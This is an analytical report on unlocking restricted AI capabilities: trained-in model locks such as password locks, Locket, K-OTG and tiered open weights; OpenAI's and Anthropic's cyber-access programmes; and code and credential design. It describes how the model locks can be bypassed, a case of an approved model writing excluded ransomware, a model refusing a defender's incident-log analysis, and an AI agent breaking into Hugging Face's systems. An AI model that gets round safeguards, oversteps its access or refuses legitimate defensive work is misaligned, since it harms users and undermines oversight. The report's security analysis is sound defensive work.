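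He et al. say that Locket prevents credential sharing because it has no secret to share. The model contains no secret, but Locket relies on the provider to identify customers, and a customer can still lend someone a login. Keeping the credential with the provider instead of in the model is still an improvement, because the provider can revoke a login by changing one record and can log who used it.

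Adapters let AI developers switch trained refusals on and off. OpenAI needed a differently trained model to lift refusals, but if a developer kept some of them in an adapter, the server could detach it for an approved user. In the tests, attaching an adapter took about a second and happened once per session, while detaching it took a fiftieth of a second. Nobody has shown that this works for dangerous capabilities on the largest models, although a smaller test on Llama 3 70B went well.

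Another weakness of Locket is that the model is unlocked by default. If a crash or a missing record keeps the server from attaching any adapters, the customer gets unrestricted access. A provider using this design would have to refuse to serve any session until it had confirmed that the right adapters were in place.

### K-OTG: a key for each role

A single shared phrase can't distinguish a programmer from a mathematician. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) gives each of three roles (general, code and maths) its own key. Each training example again comes in two versions. The version that starts with the role's key has a proper answer, and the version without it has a fixed marker that means "blocked".

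K-OTG also scrambles the model's internal state. Just before the model turns that state into word probabilities, added software shuffles the numbers, flips some of their signs and reflects them. With the right key, the software undoes these changes exactly and the model writes normally. The server uses HMAC to derive a new pattern for each request from a secret and a fresh random value, so an attacker can't learn one pattern and reuse it.

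Khan tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on sets of 20 items. With the right key, the models gave useful, suitable answers to at least 91% of prompts. With a key for the wrong role, they did so for at most 10% (3% to 8% on Llama). An exact comparison of keys would have blocked all of these. Without any key, scores fell to zero, and the model's predictions of ordinary text became useless.

The right key didn't fully restore the models' original performance. With it, Llama's score on a small set of maths problems fell from 94% before the change to 67% afterwards, while Qwen's rose from 35% to 40%. The set was too small for either change to mean much. Both models also generated text about 40% more slowly, though Khan expects better-optimised code to reduce the slowdown.

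The design's weak point is the added software. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass it, that a trusted service handles the keys, and that the server's secret stays safe. Khan also recommends that the service assign the role, instead of the model finding a key in the prompt, and that it return the blocked marker without running the model when a request is unauthorised. An ordinary check on the server would then control access. The scrambling would matter only if someone ran the model without the service's approval, and a person who can do that may well be able to remove the software too. Khan tested wrong keys but no deliberate attacks, and describes the result as practical access control, without claiming cryptographic secrecy.

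### A key that rearranges the weights

All of these schemes work best when the model stays on a server. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which the developer publishes the weights and has no server on which to check credentials. At present, such a developer can either remove a dangerous ability before release, which also takes it away from legitimate users, or decline to publish. The paper proposes a third option, called tiered language models, in which everyone gets the same weights and approved users also get a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5% of them.

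The key is a list of swaps that exchange some of the model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, with heads in other layers, and do the same with some individual neurons. The swaps move the model's weights without changing their values. In its public arrangement, the model works like any other of its size, and applying the key gives it an extra ability.

A developer can't add this to an existing model. When the researchers made random swaps in Qwen3 8B, an ordinary finished model, its abilities collapsed. They therefore train both arrangements together from the beginning, on the same public text. The movable 5% learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to manage without relying on them. In the second stage the other 95% stay fixed, and the movable part learns the private ability by minimising

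loss = error on private data with the key + β × change in the public model's predictions

The second term keeps the private training from altering what the public sees.

Training the keyed arrangement on one step in twenty adds only about 5% to the computation. In a separate comparison, with the keyed arrangement trained on every step, the public arrangement needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

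El Feghali and colleagues used models that were tiny by current standards, with 180 and 650 million parameters, and tested harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, while its public arrangement showed no improvement. It also learned to follow instructions, winning more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test with the key and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised facts about 400 invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. A version with three nested keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, also worked.

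They then attacked the memorised facts in three ways. First, they retrained the public arrangement on half of the invented people to see whether facts about the other half would surface. None did, even after 100 passes through the data. Second, they applied incomplete keys. Recall stayed near zero with up to 90% of the swaps and then rose steeply. Third, they searched the weights for traces of the key. A simple detector partly succeeded in identifying the units that the key moves, but it didn't reveal which unit swaps with which.

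The retraining result is an advance on password locks, where training on one part of the hidden material tends to release the rest. But it covers only recall of facts, and the facts were random, so nobody could infer one person's salary from another's. By contrast, someone could teach the public arrangement a skill such as Spanish from any large collection of Spanish text, without touching the hidden version. The experiments don't measure whether the locked model relearns a restricted skill faster than a model that never had it, which a defender would want to know.

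The incomplete keys also show the limits of a learned lock. El Feghali and colleagues liken the key to a cryptographic secret because most of it is useless without the rest. But a nearly correct key works to some extent, so an attacker who got that far could tell good guesses from bad ones. The researchers offer no proof of security and say that a determined attacker might search for the swaps systematically or study the model's internal activity.

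A simpler alternative is to publish the ordinary model and give approved users a separate adapter that contains the restricted ability. El Feghali and colleagues object that adapters are bulky and complicate serving, and that withholding weights prevents outside researchers from studying them. For a model of 100 billion parameters, they estimate that a key would take up 266 kilobytes and a comparable adapter 1.9 gigabytes. But the adapter has a security advantage they don't dwell on. The ordinary model doesn't contain the restricted ability, while anyone who downloads a tiered model gets all the weights behind that ability and lacks only their arrangement. The key's small size also makes it easier to leak than an adapter.

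### How they compare as credentials

The designs differ most in what happens after a secret escapes or a check fails to run:

| Design | What opens the lock | Withdrawing one user's access | If the check doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, SudoLM | A phrase in the prompt | Retrain the model and give everyone else a new phrase | Doesn't arise, since the check is part of the model |
| Identity Lock | A greeting with the model's name | The same | The same |
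| Locket | The provider's record of the customer | Change the record | The model answers everything |
| K-OTG | A role's key, or a role the service assigns | Change the record, if the service assigns roles | Untested |
| Tiered models | A list of swaps | Impossible for weights already published | The model stays in its public arrangement |

There is little reason to train a secret into the weights of a model that runs on a server. The server can compare a credential exactly, tie it to an account, count failed attempts and revoke it. The account-based approvals that AI developers already use do these things outside the model. Liu and colleagues argue that an external filter would block too much, because a model unaware of permissions may mix restricted and public knowledge in the same answer. That is a reason to make the model's behaviour adjustable, as Locket does, but the model doesn't need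 to decide who is authorised.

With open weights, the developer can't check anything after release, so a trained-in key may be the only lock available. The tiered design is the most promising of the group, but it has the worst consequences if it fails. Every approved user at a given level holds the same key, so a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it, and it permanently unlocks every published copy of the model. An approved user can also apply the key once and pass on the rearranged weights.

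A developer should therefore assume that the key will eventually become public. That may be acceptable for licensed data or for knowledge that loses its value within a year or two, but not for help with biological weapons. It is still safer to leave such an ability out of the published weights.

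## How AI developers lift safeguards for approved users

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers that they or their cloud partners run, so they don't need a lock inside the weights. As of late 2026, each company vets security teams that apply, records an entitlement on each approved team's account, and checks that requests come from that account. Neither company gives approved teams an unlock code, so outsiders have no code to work out. They can still steal a login or an API key, so many of the rules in both programmes cover how people and programs sign in.

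### One request through OpenAI's Daybreak

Suppose a bank's security team wants to analyse some malware, but OpenAI's classifiers keep blocking the work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how the bank can apply for access. The bank fills in a form, and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides which of two tiers the bank may use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis. Approval for Blue doesn't include Daybreak Red, which also covers authorised attacks such as penetration tests.

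Approval alone doesn't loosen any restrictions, because every Daybreak control is off by default. For requests from programs, an owner of the bank's OpenAI organisation has to turn on Blue for a particular project, a subdivision of the account with its own API keys. Someone who only runs the project can't do this. Staff who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, get access separately, through roles that a workspace owner assigns. In Codex, they must also turn on a Daybreak switch before sending a request.

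OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on an organisation's default project, probably because that project collects whatever nobody has put elsewhere. This may include a public chatbot, and OpenAI forbids customers from extending Daybreak to outsiders. With a separate project, the bank's chatbot can't inherit the security team's access by accident.

The team's program can now send its request with an API key from the enabled project, the name of the model (GPT-6 Sol, for instance) and a setting that specifies the tier. Keys from the bank's other projects don't carry the permission.

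The tier setting tells the server which of the account's permissions to use, so a team can send its routine work with the standard safeguards on. The setting isn't secret, and a stranger who copies it gains nothing. OpenAI loosens GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards only on requests that include the setting. Even for approved customers, it keeps the model's standard safeguards in place on Chat Completions, one of its two main programming interfaces, which leaves fewer routes on which a mistake could lift them.

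The permission also depends on the model. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue customers but keeps the standard ones on Astra and the GPT-6.2 models unless the customer has Red. Every Red organisation may use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval. Asking for Red on an ordinary model doesn't switch the request to a specialist model.

Red customers must enforce single sign-on, so staff log in through their employer's own system. If the bank disables a departing employee's work account, that person can no longer use it to log in to Daybreak. By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API also requires IP allowlisting, which means it accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. A thief with a copied key would then also have to send requests from the bank's network. This second barrier helps, but it doesn't stop someone who has already broken into that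 network.

Approved users can't always tell whether their access is on, even when everything is set up correctly. OpenAI suggests checking by asking the model to write and test an exploit for a known flaw on a local machine, but warns that a refusal may come from a setup mistake or a limit that still applies. A provider could make this clear by including the access tier it applied with each answer.

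### How a hardware key protects a login

Individual researchers can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, a physical security key and an account setting called Advanced Account Security, and must then pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the security key protects that account at later logins.

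The security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. It follows a standard called FIDO2, which replaces the password with a signature:

1. When the user registers the device, it creates a private key and a public key for that one website. OpenAI stores the public key with the account.
2. At each login, the server sends a challenge, a long random number that it hasn't used before.
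3. The browser adds the address of the page the user is actually on and hashes the two together.
4. The user touches the device, which signs the result with the private key.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key and confirms that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

The signed message has this form:

signature = Sign(private key, H(site name) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(challenge, page address))

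The flags record, among other things, that someone touched the device. Some devices also keep a counter that goes up with each use and can reveal a copied key. An attacker who records the exchange can't replay it, because the next login has a different challenge.

Phishing fails against security keys because the user never handles a secret that an attacker could steal. If a researcher follows a link to a fake login page at openai-login.example and types a password and a six-digit code, the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. With a security key, the attacker can pass along the real site's challenge, but the browser requests a key belonging to openai-login.example, and the device has none. Even if the device signed the challenge, the signed message would contain the fake address, so the real server would reject it.

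A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager signs challenges in the same way, so it resists phishing equally well. But many password managers copy passkeys between devices, and someone who takes over the account that holds them can get a copy too. For Daybreak, OpenAI therefore requires a device whose private key can't be exported.

The server receives only a public key, which doesn't show where the private key is stored, so OpenAI uses attestation to find out. During registration, the device sends information about its model, signed with another private key that the manufacturer built into the device. OpenAI checks this information and refuses devices that don't qualify, including two models from TrustKey.

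A strong login is of little use if an attacker can choose a weaker one, so Advanced Account Security turns off passwords, as well as login codes and account recovery by email or text message. A user who loses every registered sign-in method has to enter a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Anyone can copy the recovery key, so the delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice a thief. But a defender who loses their only usable device during an attack is also locked out for two days. OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait, and a user who has lost the recovery keys too may never get the account back.

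The device protects only the login. Afterwards the browser holds a session token, which is a bearer credential, and malware on the laptop can copy it. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes shorter sessions and alerts about new logins, which partly address this. The design does not prevent a researcher from logging in and handing the laptop to a friend.

OpenAI tightened these rules in stages and moved the deadline. In April 2026 it told individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June, but still accepted software passkeys. It later added the hardware requirement. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* and OpenAI's own statement on 10 August both gave 1 September as the start date. Yubico (2026), which sells the devices, announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect.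 But OpenAI's help page gives existing users until 1 October.

Until OpenAI's stricter login rule applied to existing users, they could have had access to loosened safeguards through a login that OpenAI had already decided was too weak. Providers can avoid this by setting the login requirement before they approve anyone. If they tighten it after people depend on their access, they must either lock some of them out or accept the weaker login for longer.

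### One request through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the Mythos models, with an older scheme that loosened safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. The combined programme covers all three model families and has three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Glasswing members move into the top tier and don't need new approval for the models they already use.

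The same bank would apply for Defense Access with its legal name, address and registration number, and the employee who applies must be ready to prove their own identity. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, it must also link its Amazon account. Because knowing an account number doesn't prove control of the account, Anthropic has the applicant create a verification role inside it, which requires administrator permissions.

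Higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers need proof of an established security programme and evidence of their skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A testing firm can show a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation together with the US government.

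Once the bank has approval, an administrator assigns the tier to a workspace, which is similar to an OpenAI project and again can't be the default one. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a role instead. The server can then select which cyber safeguards to apply based on the workspace or role behind a request. Anthropic's setup instructions don't ask users to name a tier each time, so people in that workspace may work with loosened safeguards even on tasks that don't require it. Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace or role and give it only to those who need it. Customers on the smaller Team plan can't limit access this way because everyone on the plan gets it.

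Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. A short list of users is an obvious precaution after the Mythos Preview incident, in which a contractor's genuine login reportedly let outsiders in. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit, presumably because administrators can give themselves access. If a customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number comes down. The safeguards should come back on when something is wrong, but carelessly adding one user could also cut off a whole team during an investigation.

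Anthropic also limits what customers may build with their access. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and under the standard arrangement the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. This rule is meant to stop approved users from reselling access, but Anthropic can enforce it only if it notices the resale.

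Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated multistage attacks, making five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts from an ordinary account at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards.

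For attacks like these, then, Red Team Access is practically the same as no safeguards. Its remaining blocks, which cover acts such as deploying ransomware, evidently didn't affect the test. The result also suggests that Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to restrict this kind of work. Loosening them let the model complete two-thirds of the attempts, so trained refusals can't have stopped more than the remaining third. At OpenAI, by contrast, removing the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed how often it complied with advanced requests. The two companies used different tests, so the percentages aren't comparable, but a Red Team credential at Anthropic seems to lift more of the restriction than a Blue one does at OpenAI.

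The remaining limits may be weaker in practice than on paper. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described getting approval within a few days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude wrote some for him anyway, and he thought the vetting wasn't robust. This is one tester's experience from April, when Anthropic still used a single-level scheme, but it is a good reason to test an approved account's restrictions as carefully as its permissions.

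### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

A bank may also want a program to scan its code every night, when nobody is there to touch a security key. Such programs have usually relied on an API key stored in a file or a settings page, and many of these keys have no expiry date.

Anthropic is phasing API keys out of its programme. Defense Access workspaces may still use keys that last at most a week, but from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will accept no keys there and will also require a phishing-resistant login. For the two higher tiers, the customer must turn off API keys before a workspace becomes active.

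Anthropic's instructions about API keys are confusing. Applicants for the higher tiers must attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, which seems unnecessary if those tiers don't allow them. The attestation may refer to keys used elsewhere in the organisation, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. A customer planning for Red Team or Specialized Access should assume that its programs will have to work without API keys.

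Anthropic recommends workload identity federation as the replacement. It relies on the cloud service that runs the bank's scanner, which can already identify the program. When the scanner needs Claude, it requests a signed statement from the cloud service, such as "This is the nightly scanner in the bank's account. This statement is for Anthropic and expires in ten minutes." The scanner sends the statement to Anthropic's server, which checks the signature with the cloud service's public key and compares the details with a rule the bank's administrator set up earlier, such as "accept the nightly scanner in this workspace". If everything matches, the server returns an access token that works for perhaps an hour, and the scanner attaches it to its requests.

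The bank no longer has to store a long-lived secret for Anthropic. The token is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use a copy, but only for a short time. Federation doesn't prevent someone who takes control of the scanner from continuing to request new tokens.

The rule also has to be narrow, naming the exact account and program. If the administrator tells Anthropic to accept any program that the cloud service vouches for, other customers of that service could get a token with the bank's access. Checking signatures would not prevent this, because the signatures would all be valid and the mistake would be in whom the bank chose to trust.

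### How the two programmes treat API keys

OpenAI still uses API keys for programs in both Daybreak tiers. The main differences are these:

| Tier | Who can apply | Number of users | How programs identify themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Set in each organisation's approval | An API key from an enabled project |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Set in each organisation's approval | The same, plus a registered network address for GPT-6 Cyber |
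| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | API keys lasting up to seven days until 15 December 2026, then none |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Without API keys |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | Without API keys |

OpenAI tells customers to keep their keys secure and use them only for the enabled project, but its onboarding guide sets no maximum lifetime for keys. Someone who steals a key from a Blue project could use it from anywhere until somebody notices, unless the customer has added restrictions. A stolen key is much less useful with GPT-6 Cyber because of the network check.

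OpenAI's programme oddly requires an individual researcher to log in with a physical device, but lets a company's software get the same tier of access with an API key, which is just a string of text. OpenAI may accept this because customers have already built many tools around API keys, and replacing them takes work. But an attacker will look for the easiest credential to steal, and for an organisation with Daybreak that is probably an API key. Anthropic's approach is safer but requires more setup from customers.

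### What the checks cost

Vetting takes time, and defenders often discover during an attack that they need access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had this problem in 2026 after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test. As *When Guardrails Go Wrong* recounts, Hugging Face asked a commercial model to analyse the attack logs, and the model refused on safety grounds. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

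In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Daybreak Blue solves the problem Hugging Face ran into. It helps only companies that already have approval, since even Anthropic's two-day target is a long time during a break-in. Security teams should apply before they need the access and check that it works.

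Hugging Face's choice also kept its logs, and any stolen passwords in them, away from an outside company. Members of Anthropic's programme generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and that data may include details of unfixed flaws. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI customers have to arrange zero data retention separately, and they generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention.

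The provider has good reason to want the records, because a valid login doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack a particular system. Without records, the provider has little chance of catching an approved user who attacks one without permission. But the records put honest customers at risk, because their most sensitive work is now stored in one more place that an attacker might break into.

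Some capable researchers can't get access. Neither company takes individual applications for its offensive tiers, although OpenAI says that a few individuals may get Red as an exception. OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government ID and may ask for a live selfie, which will put off researchers who work under a pseudonym. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration and two certified testers to get Red Team Access. These rules are easy to check and probably keep out some criminals, but they depend more on an applicant's paperwork than on skill or honesty.

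Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, several people wrote on OpenAI's forum that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. One of them had used it for more than a month and received no warning (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, 2026). Support blamed a technical problem and told the user to apply again. The new application was marked ineligible, and support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

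The users' stories are self-reported, but OpenAI confirms that it removed access from the affected accounts. It says it corrected a fault in its verification process, and it apologises for the error. It's unclear whether the faulty process had approved people who didn't qualify or the correction removed people who did. OpenAI asked the affected users to reapply under its current rules and didn't promise to restore anyone's access.

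Barring support staff from overriding verification decisions is a sensible defence against bribery and trickery, but in this case it also stopped them from repairing the company's own mistake. A provider could keep this rule and still offer a proper appeal. For example, two reviewers outside the support team could examine the original approval and restore it if both agreed. The provider should also warn users before it removes access for an administrative reason, unless it suspects misuse.

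## Choosing between derived codes and random codes

Providers that approve access by account still need codes in some cases. OpenAI's scheme includes a recovery key, which users save in case they lose their security keys. A provider may also want to send a newly approved customer a one-time invitation code, or to unlock a machine in a laboratory with no network connection by having someone type in a number they hear over the phone.

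Keyed derivation and random codes are both sound ways to make a code, and both avoid the weakness of the handset codes. Keyed derivation relies on a secret master key, while random codes need a central record of who holds each one. The choice depends mostly on whether the issuer can better guard the key or the record, and on how much it would lose if it failed to do so.

### Computing codes with a master key

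Suppose a company has sold 200,000 laboratory instruments, each of which runs an AI model without a network connection. The company wants to lift one safeguard on the instruments of approved laboratories. With keyed derivation, it computes each code like this:

code = truncate( HMAC(master key, version ‖ purpose ‖ device ID ‖ counter) )

The device ID makes each instrument's code different. The purpose names the safeguard, so a code for cyber work doesn't lift the limits on biology. The version records which master key and format the company used, so the company can change either later. The counter goes up when the company replaces a code, so a customer whose code has leaked can get a new one for the same instrument. An attacker may know all four inputs, because only the master key is secret.

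The software has to keep the inputs apart. If it simply joins the digits, device 12 with counter 3 and device 1 with counter 23 both become 123, and the two devices get the same code. Giving each field a fixed length solves this.

HMAC with SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters, which is too long to read easily over the phone, so the company keeps only part of the output. Shortening the code makes it easier to guess but doesn't help anyone find the master key, provided that the key came from a secure random generator and is long enough. If the master key were only 40 bits, an attacker making a billion guesses a second could try every possible key in 18 minutes, and two genuine eight-digit codes would be enough to confirm the right key.

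*Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (Chen, 2022), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies how to derive further keys from a secret key with one of the standard functions HMAC, CMAC or KMAC. NIST updated the document in February 2024. It covers keys for machines, so a designer who wants codes that people can type still has to decide how much of the output to keep.

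The main attraction of keyed derivation is that the company has very little to look after. The master key is 32 bytes that rarely change, and the company can keep paper copies in two safes. If a fire destroys its computers, the company can type the key into a new one and recompute any customer's code. The only other thing it needs is the current counter, which the instrument can display for the customer to read out.

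### Keeping the master key out of the product

The formula works as it stands if a server checks the codes, because the master key can stay there. An instrument that checks codes itself would need the key too, so 200,000 customers would each own a copy. The company can avoid this by deriving in two steps:

device key = HMAC(master key, version ‖ device ID)

code = truncate( HMAC(device key, purpose ‖ counter) )

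The factory writes only the device key into the instrument. An owner who extracts the key can compute every code for that instrument, but none for anyone else's.

In KeeLoq, a system for remote controls that open garage and car doors, each remote had its own key, but the receiver held a manufacturer key from which it could derive the remotes' keys. *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker could recover this manufacturer key from receivers that anyone could buy. The attacker could then derive the remotes' keys too, so giving each remote a different key offered little protection.

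Volkswagen Group's cars were even less protected. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016) found that the remote locking of most VW Group cars had relied on a few worldwide cryptographic keys for almost 20 years. The researchers recovered these keys from control units in the cars. Anyone with the right key could clone a driver's remote after intercepting one signal from it. The group sold almost 100 million cars between 2002 and 2015, and the researchers had strong indications that the vast majority were vulnerable.

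Better ciphers didn't protect VW's cars. The oldest of the four systems that Garcia and colleagues analysed had no key and relied on an undisclosed procedure. The next two used a cipher with far too many possible keys to try, and the newest used a published cipher with no known practical attack. But VW put the same key into every car that used a given system, so an attacker could copy the key from one car instead of attacking the cipher.

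A full repair would have required updating or replacing the control unit in each car and each driver's remote. Garcia and colleagues thought VW was unlikely to do this soon, although the company told them that its latest cars use individual keys.

In both cases, the makers put their most valuable secret into products they sold to the public. A company that keeps its master key on one well-guarded machine avoids that mistake, but a leak of that key would still expose every code.

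### What separate batch keys save

The company can limit the damage by dividing its 200,000 instruments into 200 batches of 1,000 and giving each batch its own random master key. A thief who gets one key can then compute codes for only 1,000 instruments, or half a percent of the total.

This works only if the keys don't leak together. If the company derives all 200 batch keys from one grand master key, the thief needs only that one. Keeping 200 unrelated keys in the same folder is hardly safer, since the thief could take them all at once.

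Keeping them apart is harder than it sounds. Bellovin (2011), in *The RSA SecurID Problem*, considered a maker of login tokens that changed its master key every day. This would limit what a thief could do with any one key, but the maker would accumulate old master keys and couldn't easily keep them offline, because some customer would always need one. The instrument company's support desk has the same difficulty if it takes calls about all 200 batches.

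Splitting the instruments into batches of 1,000 also doesn't necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. With one master key, the company expects to lose 1% of 200,000 instruments, or 2,000 a year. With 200 independent keys, it expects two leaks a year of 1,000 instruments each, which is the same average loss. The chance of at least one leak in a year rises from 1% to about 87%.

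Batch keys are still worth having because a leak that exposed a thousand instruments would be recoverable. The company could write to the owners and send an engineer, whereas a leak that exposed all 200,000 might end the product. Smaller batches further limit the damage from each leak but give the company more keys to store. With batches of one instrument, the company would be keeping a central record of a separate secret for every device.

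### Random codes and a central record

For a random credential, the issuer gives a new random 16-byte code to one holder and records whose it is, what it permits and when it expires. When someone presents a code, the server checks it against the entry for the account making the request. The codes are unrelated, so an attacker who has collected a thousand of them learns nothing about any other.

Each person or program should have their own code, because withdrawing one that a team of 30 shares cuts off all 30.

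A record of 200,000 instruments at sixteen bytes each takes only 3.2 megabytes. Storage is therefore no longer a reason to derive codes, though avoiding a database was a reasonable aim for a handset maker in the 1990s. An AI provider with approved accounts has even less reason to avoid a database, since it already needs one for entitlements and can add a column for the hash of each code.

NIST covers random generators in a separate series, SP 800-90, which deals with the unpredictable physical source, the algorithm that stretches its output and the ways to combine them. Most designers should leave random generation to the operating system. The main exception is a device that creates its own code when first switched on, because it may not yet have gathered enough unpredictable data. The factory can avoid this problem by generating the random code on a factory computer and writing it into the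 device.

Keeping the record available is the larger burden. If the server can't reach it, no code works. The issuer therefore needs a second copy that it keeps up to date, because a server using last night's backup would reject codes issued this morning and accept codes withdrawn this morning.

Restoring the record can also be circular. Bellovin asked how a customer who had lost its token database would prove its identity to a vendor that held the backup. If the customer had to use a token, the vendor would need another database to check it. Staff who restore an override system should likewise be able to log in without using that system.

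How much a thief gains from the record depends on what the issuer stores. A server that only checks codes can store their hashes and discard the codes. The instrument company has to keep its codes in recoverable form, because a laboratory may win approval three years after buying an instrument, and the support desk then has to read out the code that the factory wrote into that instrument. Encrypting the codes helps, but the support desk needs the decryption key, and a thief who steals both the record and the key gains as much as one who steals a master key.

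### The SecurID breach

SecurID tokens were a common way for office workers to log in. Each token holds a clock and a secret key called a seed. Every 30 to 60 seconds, it computes a keyed hash of the time and shows the result as a new number. The employer's server looks up the seed by the token's serial number and repeats the calculation. The worker usually types a PIN as well.

In March 2011 RSA, the company behind SecurID, told customers in an open letter that intruders had taken information specifically related to the product. RSA was confident that the intruders couldn't use it for a successful direct attack on customers, but said it could weaken customers' logins as part of a broader attack. RSA didn't mention seeds in the letter. The security company Sophos later wrote that there was growing evidence that the seeds were no longer secret, though RSA hadn't directly confirmed this at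 the time.

By June, RSA had confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have" (*RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens*, 2011). Infosecurity Magazine put the cost of replacing tokens and monitoring customers' transactions at $66 million.

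The known harm was smaller than that figure suggests. In *Written Testimony*, Coviello (2011) told a committee of the US Congress that October that RSA knew of only one organisation where the stolen information had been used in an attack, which the organisation had reported as unsuccessful. He had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but an attacker with a seed would still have needed to know which worker carried that token, and usually the worker's PIN as well. An issuer of override codes can get similar protection by accepting codes only from logged-in accounts.

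If the thieves did take seeds, it hardly matters whether RSA had drawn them at random or computed them. Bellovin raised both possibilities in the week of the announcement, but stressed that he was speculating. Random generation prevents a thief from working out one seed from another, but it doesn't help if the thief has the whole list.

Bellovin doubted that the trouble lay in how RSA made or stored its keys, since he expected a company like RSA to have handled those risks. He worried more about the ordinary software that adds and deletes users and makes backups. An intruder who controlled that software could steal existing keys or insert new ones. This danger is greater for a central record than for a master key, because people and programs change the record every day. Any row added to the record is a working credential that no cryptographic check will reject.

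### How long the code should be

The necessary code length depends on whether the system limits the attacker's guesses. If a device locks permanently after ten wrong entries, an attacker has a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing its random eight-digit code. But an attacker who doesn't care which device they open can make ten attempts on each of a million devices and expect 0.1 successes, which is about a 10% chance of opening at least one. If the lock resets every night, the same attacker opens a device about every ten days on average.

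A server makes codes much easier to guess if it accepts any live code without checking which account it belongs to. With 50,000 eight-digit codes live, one guess in 2,000 will succeed. Limiting attempts per account doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't named an account. The server should find the account first and compare the code only with that account's entry.

The limit on attempts disappears when an attacker copies the hash of a code from a device or a stolen record and tests guesses on another computer. At an assumed billion guesses a second, the times to try every possible code are:

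| Code | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 16 digits | 10¹⁶ | About 116 days |
| 16 characters from a 32-letter alphabet | 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴ | About 38 million years |
| 128 random bits | 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

On average the attacker finds the code in half that time. A billion guesses per second is a round figure, and a well-funded attacker could do better. A thousand such machines could try every sixteen-digit code in under three hours, but trying every 128-bit code would still take them about 10¹⁹ years.

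The issuer can hinder an attacker by using a hash that is deliberately slow to compute. If each guess takes a tenth of a second instead of a billionth, trying every eight-digit code on one machine takes 116 days, the same as trying every sixteen-digit code with a fast hash. A slow hash helps with short codes that people choose or have to remember. If the issuer can choose a longer code, the extra length gives much more protection than a slow hash.

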